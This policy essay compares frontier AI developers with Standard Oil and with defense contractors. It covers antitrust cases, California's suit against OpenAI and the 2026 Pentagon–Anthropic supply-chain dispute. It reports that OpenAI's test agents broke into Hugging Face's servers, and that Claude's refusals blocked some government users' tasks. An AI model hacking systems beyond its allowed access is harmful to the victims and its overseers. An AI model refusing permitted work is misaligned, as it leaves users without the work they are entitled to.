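Investors have taken the remedies calmly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained about $1.3 trillion in market value, or 45 percent, in the year after Mehta's ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Its AI business explains part of the increase. Standard Oil's shares also rose after its breakup, so we can't judge whether a remedy is weak from a rising share price.

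### Investigations and lawsuits involving AI developers

Antitrust officials have looked closely at cloud companies' investments in AI developers. The law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy writes in Bloomberg's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) that Microsoft had invested roughly $13 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon had committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic, which also had billions from Google. These investors sell computing power to the developers and compete with them in AI.

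The FTC demanded documents about these partnerships in January 2024, and a year later its staff published a report that identified risks in exclusive cloud arrangements, revenue sharing and rights that give an investor influence without formal control. The agency also looked into deals in which a large company hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection. As of May 2026, the FTC had brought no case over these partnerships or deals. In Britain, the competition authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger.

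Krishnamurthy explains that officials hesitate because, if they had barred Microsoft from investing in OpenAI, Microsoft might have spent the money on its own models, leaving OpenAI with less money to compete. The railroads' rebates to Standard Oil were easier to condemn because they strengthened the largest refiner, whereas the cloud companies' money helped start-ups challenge Google.

The closest thing to a Standard Oil case against a frontier developer is a lawsuit by a competitor. In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies xAI and X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. They alleged a conspiracy to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Apple and OpenAI replied that the arrangement was never exclusive. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims,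 with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 but kept those against OpenAI. It adds that the European Union's Digital Markets Act already lets officials regulate large virtual assistants without first proving a monopoly, but that they have never applied it to one.

ChatGPT subscribers have also sued Microsoft, accusing it of raising the price of ChatGPT by making OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a judge dismissed the antitrust claim but let other claims continue.

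A different group of users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September 2026. They say the companies broke the law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", or slow down AI development together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Because the users allege a conspiracy among competitors, they don't have to show that any company has a monopoly, but they must show a real agreement that harmed competition.

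AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Some senators tried to add one to the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The request could be sincere, because a company that truly wanted to slow down would have good reason to fear a lawsuit if it did so with its competitors. The request for legal protection is closer to AT&T's history than to Standard Oil's.

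On September 30, 2026, the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC also enforces antitrust law, but it chose different powers for this investigation, its biggest into frontier developers.

### Whether to act early

Corrigan (2025), an analyst at Georgetown University, argues in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them* that waiting to act would repeat the mistakes of the past two decades. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own the clouds, phones, browsers and office software that AI start-ups need to reach customers, and they have used such advantages against competitors before. Corrigan thinks antitrust suits come too late to be enough, so he also wants rules much like those Narechania and Sitaraman propose and a right for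 users to move their data.

The law professor Jonathan Barnett argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers are a sensible division of labor, in which cloud companies supply money and computing power and developers supply the research. Most developers also deal with several cloud companies, so no single cloud company can easily shut out the others. Barnett compares early antitrust intervention to the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have yet to commit. He adds that dominant technology companies have often fallen quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone.

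Events since then favor Barnett on whether the cloud companies were quietly absorbing their partners. If they had been, Anthropic would not have sold shares to the public at a valuation above a trillion dollars. But Corrigan's worry about distribution has held up better. A developer can be worth a trillion dollars and still depend on competitors for its servers and for a place on phones. The examples of Nokia and BlackBerry do little to address that worry, because Apple could reach their customers without needing anything from them.

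Acting early is easier to defend when the measure does little damage if the fear was wrong. A rule that lets customers take their data to another model does very little harm to a competitive market, but forcing Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI in 2023 might have left OpenAI short of money and strengthened Google. Standard Oil's history supports both acting early and waiting. The government did not act until Standard had bought most of its industry, but new oil fields had begun to erode Standard's share before the court ordered the breakup.

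### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. The suit arose from an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack involving hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face told it.

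The claims concern safety, not monopoly. Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards. Despite its name, that law covers all kinds of deceptive business practices. He also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

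The resemblance to Standard Oil is that a state sued. Ohio sued Standard sixteen years before the federal government did, and its attorney general, David Watson, like Bonta, used ordinary state law rather than antitrust law. Earlier, in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had used their authority over charities to attach conditions to OpenAI's restructuring, much as Watson had used Standard's charter.

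A state may have more power over OpenAI than Ohio had over Standard Oil, which could change its legal headquarters and keep operating as before. OpenAI does much of its research in San Francisco and could hardly follow different testing rules elsewhere. But even if California Attorney General Rob Bonta wins everything he asks for, OpenAI will become more careful without losing market share.

### Predictions from Standard Oil

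If frontier AI developers follow Standard Oil's path, the first step should be public exposure of how one of them shuts out competitors. A journalist like Ida Tarbell would document secret terms, such as a cloud company charging one developer far less than the others or refusing to serve a competitor. News about dangerous models, however alarming, wouldn't have the same effect because it leads people to ask for safety rules rather than antitrust action. The FTC staff's report on partnerships is a mild example of such exposure, since it described the deals in detail but accused nobody of breaking the law.

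If the Standard Oil precedent applies to AI firms, we should expect state attorneys general to sue a developer for harming competition. California's case against OpenAI isn't that kind of suit, though it shows that a state is willing to take on a leading developer without waiting for the federal government. Several states suing together over an exclusive distribution deal would be much better evidence that the precedent applies.

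A federal case should follow, in which the Justice Department or the FTC accuses a developer of monopolizing a market for AI. Private suits such as xAI's are weaker evidence because competitors have their own reasons to sue. Google is the most likely target because it owns a leading model and the search engine, browser and phone software through which people could reach it, and a court has already found that it abused its position in one of those markets. A federal case against Anthropic or OpenAI would be more surprising, and would probably require one of them to gain a large lead over other developers.

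The last prediction is that a court will order an AI developer to separate part of its business and the order will survive on appeal. A company spinning off its AI lab to please investors would not fulfill the prediction. Separation would be easiest where a company bought its AI business, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014 and SpaceX did with xAI. A court could more easily make the cloud companies sell their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic than split up either developer.

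A court order to break up an AI firm would take years. The Google search case took almost five years to reach a remedy and more than six to reach argument on appeal. At that pace, a suit filed in January 2027 would be argued on appeal in 2033. The absence of a breakup by the end of 2026 is therefore almost no evidence against the precedent. A federal complaint would be an earlier sign. If one developer has held most of the market for years and no complaint has been filed by the early 2030s, the comparison with Standard Oil will look weak.

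## Defense contractors and their dependence on one customer

The Pentagon can change a supplier's terms at the next contract negotiation, whereas an antitrust case against a large company can take a decade. The suppliers with the most at stake are the defense primes, which contract directly with a defense ministry for major weapons and manage the subcontractors. Private investors own them through publicly traded shares, but the US government decides much of what they make, whom they sell it to and how much profit they earn.

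### Control without ownership

The military normally decides what a weapon should do before anyone builds it. The specifications for a fighter aircraft cover range, payload, visibility to radar and thousands of smaller details. The government also pays for much of the research. According to Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing for 2025, the government may use inventions that a contractor develops with public money and may let the contractor's competitors use them too.

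Government auditors examine the contractor's books. In some negotiations the contractor has to disclose and certify all its cost data. It must follow special accounting rules on which costs it can charge to the government, and officials have to approve its accounting, estimating and purchasing systems. The government can cancel any contract for its own convenience, though it then generally pays the costs so far plus a profit on them. A contractor often starts urgent work before the two sides agree on a price. If they never agree, the government can impose the terms, and the contractor has to do the work unless it wins an appeal.

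Contractors also need the government's permission to sell abroad. They either get an export license or sell through the US government, which buys the weapon on an ally's behalf. Officials can stop contractors from merging, too. When Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman in 1998, the Justice Department sued with the Pentagon's support, and the companies abandoned the deal.

The government is both the customer and the auditor of defense contractors. Telephone regulators also audited AT&T, but AT&T designed its own network and sold its service to the public.

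### Who pays when costs rise

Nobody knows exactly what a new weapon will cost, so the contract has to settle who bears the risk. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Many contracts fall in between, and the government and the contractor share any difference between the expected and actual cost.

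Suppose the Pentagon orders a radar that both sides expect to cost $100 million, with a profit of $10 million. If the actual cost is C, in millions of dollars, the contractor's profit is

10 + s(100 − C)

where s is the contractor's share of any saving or overrun. A cost-plus contract with a fixed fee sets s at 0, and a fixed-price contract sets it at 1.

| Contract | If the radar costs $90 million | If the radar costs $130 million |
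|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus (s = 0) | Government pays $100 million, profit $10 million | Government pays $140 million, profit $10 million |
| Shared (s = 0.3) | Government pays $103 million, profit $13 million | Government pays $131 million, profit $1 million |
| Fixed-price (s = 1) | Government pays $110 million, profit $20 million | Government pays $110 million, loss $20 million |

A contractor on a cost-plus contract gains nothing from that contract by being careful with money, so the government needs auditors. A fixed-price contractor has a strong incentive to save money, but it may refuse the job, ask for a much higher price or lose a lot of money. According to Medici List, a summary of company filings, Boeing lost about $5 billion in 2024 on five fixed-price development programs, including the KC-46A tanker aircraft. Fixed prices suit products the contractor has built many times before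 and are riskier for new ones.

### From dozens of contractors to five

In the fall of 1993, about two dozen defense executives had dinner at the Pentagon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts that William Perry, then the deputy secretary of defense, told them afterward to expect deep, lasting cuts. With the Cold War over, there would no longer be enough orders for everyone. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that the government could afford roughly one prime contractor for each type of equipment, and that the executives understood it wouldn't block mergers. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas two years later.

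Dubach writes that 51 prime contractors became five within four years, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives a starting figure of more than 75 firms and a period of two decades. The figure of 51, which the Defense Department used in a 2022 report on competition, is the number of aerospace and defense primes in the early 1990s. The larger figure comes from a chart that covers a longer series of mergers and so includes more companies. Four years is too short for either count, because Northrop Grumman was still buying large contractors in 2001 and 2002.

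The five companies left in both counts are Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. They get only about a third of the Pentagon's contract money, and the rest goes to thousands of other companies. Bargaining depends more on how many companies can make a particular weapon than on how many sell to the Pentagon overall. The Defense Department's 2022 report found that the number of tactical missile suppliers had fallen from 13 to three since the 1990s, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft suppliers from eight to three.

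The government had good reason to want fewer contractors, because it was paying for half-empty factories through the overhead in its contracts. It reimbursed merging companies for some of the cost of closing plants because it expected lower prices later. But a merger can leave nobody to make a competing offer. Suppose one company can build a batch of missiles for $90 million and another for $95 million. If they compete, the Pentagon pays a little under $95 million. If they merge and close a plant, the cost may fall to $85 million, but the Pentagon gains only if its auditors and negotiators can hold the price below $95 million.

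Consolidation also made it harder for the Pentagon to threaten to buy elsewhere. It plans to buy 2,456 F-35 fighters, which only Lockheed Martin makes and which the company can't sell to anyone else without the government's permission. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly, a market with one buyer and one seller, in which the price depends on which side could better withstand a breakdown in the talks. This can also happen without mergers. According to RTX's *2025 Annual Report*, the company has been the only supplier of a Navy system for sharing radar data since 1985, eight years before Perry's dinner.

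### What the Defense Production Act allows

Procurement rules apply to companies that choose to sell to the government. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, a few months into the Korean War, also lets the president give orders to companies that don't.

Officials use the priority order more than any other power under the Defense Production Act. An agency attaches a rating to its order, and the company normally has to accept the order and fill it before any unrated one. Suppose a chip company makes 10,000 processors a month and has promised them all to two cloud companies. If the Pentagon places a rated order for 3,000, those go out first, the cloud companies divide the other 7,000, and the Act protects the chip company from lawsuits over the delay. The Pentagon still pays for its processors. Arms makers receive rated orders all the time.

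The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated (priority) order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A rated order could therefore put the Pentagon ahead of an AI developer's other customers for computing capacity, but it is much less clear that such an order could make the developer retrain a model or drop its usage rules, as officials threatened to try with Anthropic in February 2026.

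The president can also allocate materials across the whole economy. Officials divided steel, copper and aluminum among industries this way during the Korean War, and a government could in principle do the same with scarce AI chips among developers. A third part of the Act provides loans, guarantees and purchase commitments for companies that build capacity the country needs. The government has used it to fund aluminum and titanium production and, more recently, strategic minerals. Officials can also use the Act to demand information. President Biden did so in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

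Forcing an AI developer to cooperate may not get the government what it wants. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines the government taking a model on its own terms and finding it out of date within months. The government then compels the lab to train a more obedient version. A few senior researchers resign, investors worry about political risk, competitors pull ahead, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

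This is a thought experiment, and at least one step in it looks too pessimistic. Anthropic had a public fight with the Pentagon and still raised about $81 billion nine months later. But the part about researchers is believable, because a steel mill under government orders still has its furnaces, while AI researchers in California can move to a competitor whenever they like.

### How much money comes from the government

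Dubach compares the government's share of revenue at defense contractors and AI developers to argue that the developers will follow Lockheed's path, but several of the essay's figures need correcting.

Lockheed Martin gets 92.5 percent of its revenue from government contracts, according to Dubach. The company itself reports that 72 percent of its 2025 sales went to the US government, including 63 percent to the Defense Department. Dubach's figure may include sales to foreign governments, which are important to the company but don't give Washington the same power over it.

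The essay's 35.8 percent for Boeing is the defense division's share of 2024 revenue, not the government's share. In 2025 the division brought in $27.2 billion of the company's $89.5 billion in revenue, according to Boeing (2026). The US government supplied 91 percent of the division's revenue, including sales to allies that it arranged, according to the filing data in *Segment and Revenue Information*. That is about $25 billion, or 28 percent of Boeing's total. Boeing's services division also works for the military, so the 35 percent that Medici List gives for all US government contracts is plausible.

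The US government's share of RTX's sales is harder to determine. The essay gives 55 percent, but the share is probably closer to 40 percent than 55. Raytheon, the company's main defense division, had adjusted sales of $28 billion in 2025, about 32 percent of RTX's total, and some of its customers are foreign. RTX's other divisions sell engines and electronics to the armed forces as well as to airlines. Defense made up $107 billion of RTX's $268 billion in outstanding orders, according to GovConWire's *RTX Posts Double-Digit Growth in 2025*.

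According to Dubach, Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies, spy agencies and companies, got 53.7 percent of its 2025 revenue from governments. Some of its government customers are foreign, such as Britain's health service.

The essay estimates that OpenAI gets 5 percent of its revenue from government, which would have been about $650 million in 2025. The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies that year were worth up to $200 million each, according to Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026), so OpenAI would have needed a lot of other government business to reach 5 percent. As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to publish the share.

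Anthropic's own statements set an upper limit on the Pentagon's share of its revenue. In March 2026 its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue depended on work for the Defense Department, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, cites the company's listing documents for revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives another $16.8 billion for the third quarter. The defense-related revenue, being under a billion dollars, is at most 3 percent of the total for those nine months and a smaller share of the full year's. Civilian agencies would add something, so the essay's 2 percent for the whole government is reasonable.

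| Company | Revenue | Share from government |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $75.0 billion (2025) | 72% |
| RTX | $88.6 billion (2025) | Roughly 40%, an estimate |
| Boeing | $89.5 billion (2025) | About 35% |
| Palantir | $4.5 billion (2025) | 54%, including foreign governments |
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion (2025) | Probably below 5% |
| Anthropic | $33.1 billion (January to September 2026) | Defense Department at most 3% |

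The government can hurt a company more than these shares suggest, because many private customers also sell to the Pentagon. Suppose an AI developer gets 2 percent of its revenue from the government and 30 percent from companies with defense contracts. If the government blacklists the developer and those companies move a fifth of their business elsewhere as a precaution, the developer loses another 6 percent of its revenue, three times the direct loss.

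Rao's estimates followed the same pattern. He thought the government's actions could cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026 across its whole business. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the Pentagon's order covered only the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, as a direct part of defense contracts. But cautious customers may not want to risk a use that turns out to be covered. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus in October that the dispute could still lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

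### Are AI developers becoming contractors?

Dubach expects AI developers to become defense contractors faster than Lockheed did, mainly through classified work. Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others agreed in spring 2026 to offer their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. To work there, a developer needs separate buildings and computers, and employees with security clearances, which take an average of 243 days to process. Only US citizens can normally get a clearance, which excludes many AI researchers. A developer that has met these requirements has an advantage over its competitors and a reason to keep the government happy. Once the Pentagon has built classified systems around a model, replacing the model is expensive.

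Long government contracts also appeal to companies with large bills. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic got 80 percent of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use, many of whom have made no long-term commitment, but it owes years of rent on computing equipment. Phenomenal World describes defense work as a hedge for technology companies that are struggling to make AI profitable.

The amounts are still small for companies of this size. Dubach was struck that the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for AI and autonomous systems, $13.4 billion, almost matched Anthropic's annual revenue in February. By the third quarter Anthropic was earning more than that every three months, and much of the request was for drones and other unmanned vehicles. Private investors have also supplied more than any defense budget would. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public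 offering and still had $131 billion of it. The profitability problem looks less urgent too, since Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year, though the timing of payments helped.

Palantir has become less dependent on governments, although it is supposed to be the model for this transition. Governments' share of its revenue fell from 58.2 percent in 2021 to 53.7 percent in 2025 because its sales to companies grew faster. That makes it a counterexample to Dubach's description of defense work as a ratchet that turns only one way.

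The Pentagon also has less control over technology that already exists, such as a language model, than over a missile it commissions. Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, said in 2021 that in Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer" and had to change how it did business. She helped popularize other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most contracting rules and leave everything open to negotiation, including rights to inventions. The Pentagon attracted technology companies partly by giving up the audits and standard terms it uses to control Lockheed Martin. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the Pentagon signed about 1,700 of these agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, worth $18 billion that year. Frank Kendall, who once ran the Pentagon's purchasing, warns that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold the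 contractor to account.

Anthropic's directors have an unusual reason to resist pressure from a customer. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the responsible development of AI alongside the interests of shareholders. They could cite this duty to defend turning down a profitable contract.

The case against comparing AI firms to defense contractors is stronger for now, but it depends on continued private investment. Lockheed nearly went bankrupt over a civilian airliner in 1971, and Congress rescued it with $250 million in loan guarantees. If investors stopped funding AI, a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments might accept a similar rescue, with classified work and government supervision among the conditions.

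### Predictions from defense contracting

Officials can use contracts and priority orders without waiting for Congress or a court, so if defense contractors are a good precedent for frontier AI firms, some results should already be visible in 2025 and 2026. A lack of results would be much stronger evidence against this precedent than the lack of a breakup is against the Standard Oil comparison.

If AI developers are becoming defense contractors, at least one of them should come to depend on the government as a customer. A fifth of revenue would be a reasonable threshold, since it is well below Boeing's share and far above anything likely at OpenAI or Anthropic today. Redesigning its main model to meet military requirements would also show that a developer depends on the government. Selling the Pentagon a special version wouldn't, because car makers sell the military special versions of their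 trucks without depending on it.

If frontier AI firms come to resemble defense contractors, officials would probably also decide how the military may use a model and which foreigners may have it. The clearest evidence would be the Pentagon insisting on its own rules of use instead of the developer's. Export licenses for models are weaker evidence, because the government also licenses exports by chipmakers that sell very little to it. The match would be closer if the government approved a model's foreign customers one at a time, as it does for fighter aircraft.

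A supplier that refuses the government's terms can expect to lose government business, and perhaps other customers with it. Federal procurement rules allow officials to bar a contractor only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. Exclusion works best when the government has another supplier. In 2003 the Air Force suspended Boeing's rocket units because employees had obtained a competitor's documents, but it needed the rockets and granted exceptions for some launches. The Pentagon could do without any one AI developer more easily than without Lockheed Martin.

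The government should protect the suppliers it keeps. Lockheed Martin's *2025 Annual Report* describes seven-year agreements with the Pentagon to triple production of one missile interceptor and quadruple production of another. These agreements let the company build factories without worrying about next year's orders. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be guaranteed purchases over several years, first claim on scarce chips, or an emergency loan. Short contracts open to every developer wouldn't fit this pattern. Protection would also make it harder over time for the government to exclude a supplier, because once only two companies could run models on classified networks, the Pentagon would have to think carefully before banning either.

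## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept the department's terms for using Claude or lose its place as a supplier. Anthropic refused, and within a week the department had excluded it under two laws meant to protect government computers from sabotage and spying. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the exclusion.

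### The contract and the two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a relationship that went well for almost two years. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. It began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

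Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But its usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself would pick a target and attack it.

In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract through which the department buys AI services, requiring each to permit any lawful use.

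Such a clause leaves the limits to Congress, the courts and the department's own lawyers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. An agency that lawfully bought the location records of millions of phones could never hire enough analysts to follow every owner's movements, but a model might do it overnight. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was more practical. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake could cause.

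The department objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations, but Anthropic had no technical means of exercising one. Once it delivered the model, it could not see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off, so the restrictions on Claude Gov were only promises in a contract. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander could reasonably dislike having to make such a call.

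### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the Pentagon couldn't do without it.

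Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. An airline that flew troops and used Claude to answer passengers' emails would have had to stop doing one of the two.

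Michael afterward wrote a four-page risk assessment, dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its official notice, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based his determination on two statutes, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) The statutes look similar, but differences between them affected the outcome.

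| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Systems covered | The Defense Department's national security systems | Information technology used by federal agencies |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions or otherwise subverting a system | Also extracting data or "otherwise manipulate" |
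| Where Anthropic sued | A federal trial court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), the 2018 law requires a company to bring its challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice. The older law has no such rule, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in California. It also used the California case to challenge Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

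On March 26 Lin blocked the measures before her while the case continued, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. Contractors therefore still couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. In the order, which MeriTalk quotes, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

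### The California judgment

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. In his memo, Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion even if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was unconvinced, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years and nobody had called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

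She also held that the older statute didn't fit Anthropic, because she read it as covering hidden acts by adversaries, and Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. The government conceded that Claude posed no more technical risk than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only the claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

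The department had also skipped required steps. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth didn't discuss any milder measures in his letters to Congress, though the statute requires him to. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the penalties began, and Lin held that this violated due process. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

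Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She emphasized that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean operating or controlling something skillfully, whether or not the motive is bad. On that reading, a well-meaning supplier can be a supply-chain risk if its product might not do what the government needs.

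The majority thought the department had good reason to worry about this. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would perform when they needed it.

Lin's earlier account appears to cover some of the same events, and makes them sound less serious. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the military operation while talking to a contractor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Such a conversation could still make a buyer uneasy, but it is weak evidence that a supplier will interfere.

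The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but denied that it had caused the exclusion. Its reasoning, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department gave it a large contract anyway. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. They acted only when he rejected the clause. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

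Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. As CCIA recounts, she warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. She would have ruled for Anthropic based on her reading of the law, so she didn't reach the First Amendment claim. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

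On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Leon Panetta, a former head of both the CIA and the Defense Department, supported the request. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

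### A buyer's choice or a punishment

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, defends the buyer's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This worry is reasonable even if the supplier is honest, since a model can refuse a task in a situation that nobody tested.

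Rao raised a related point in May when she called the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every leading AI model is a black box, including those the Pentagon bought instead. Opacity is a reason to test models carefully, and the department was already testing each new version of Claude before using it.

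Both sides agreed that the department could stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government's best argument for going further is that Claude was also part of products it bought from other contractors, so canceling Anthropic's contract would have left Claude in military systems. Lin answered that Michael's memo did not include this reason and that the ordinary rules for barring a contractor already restrict subcontracts. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude.

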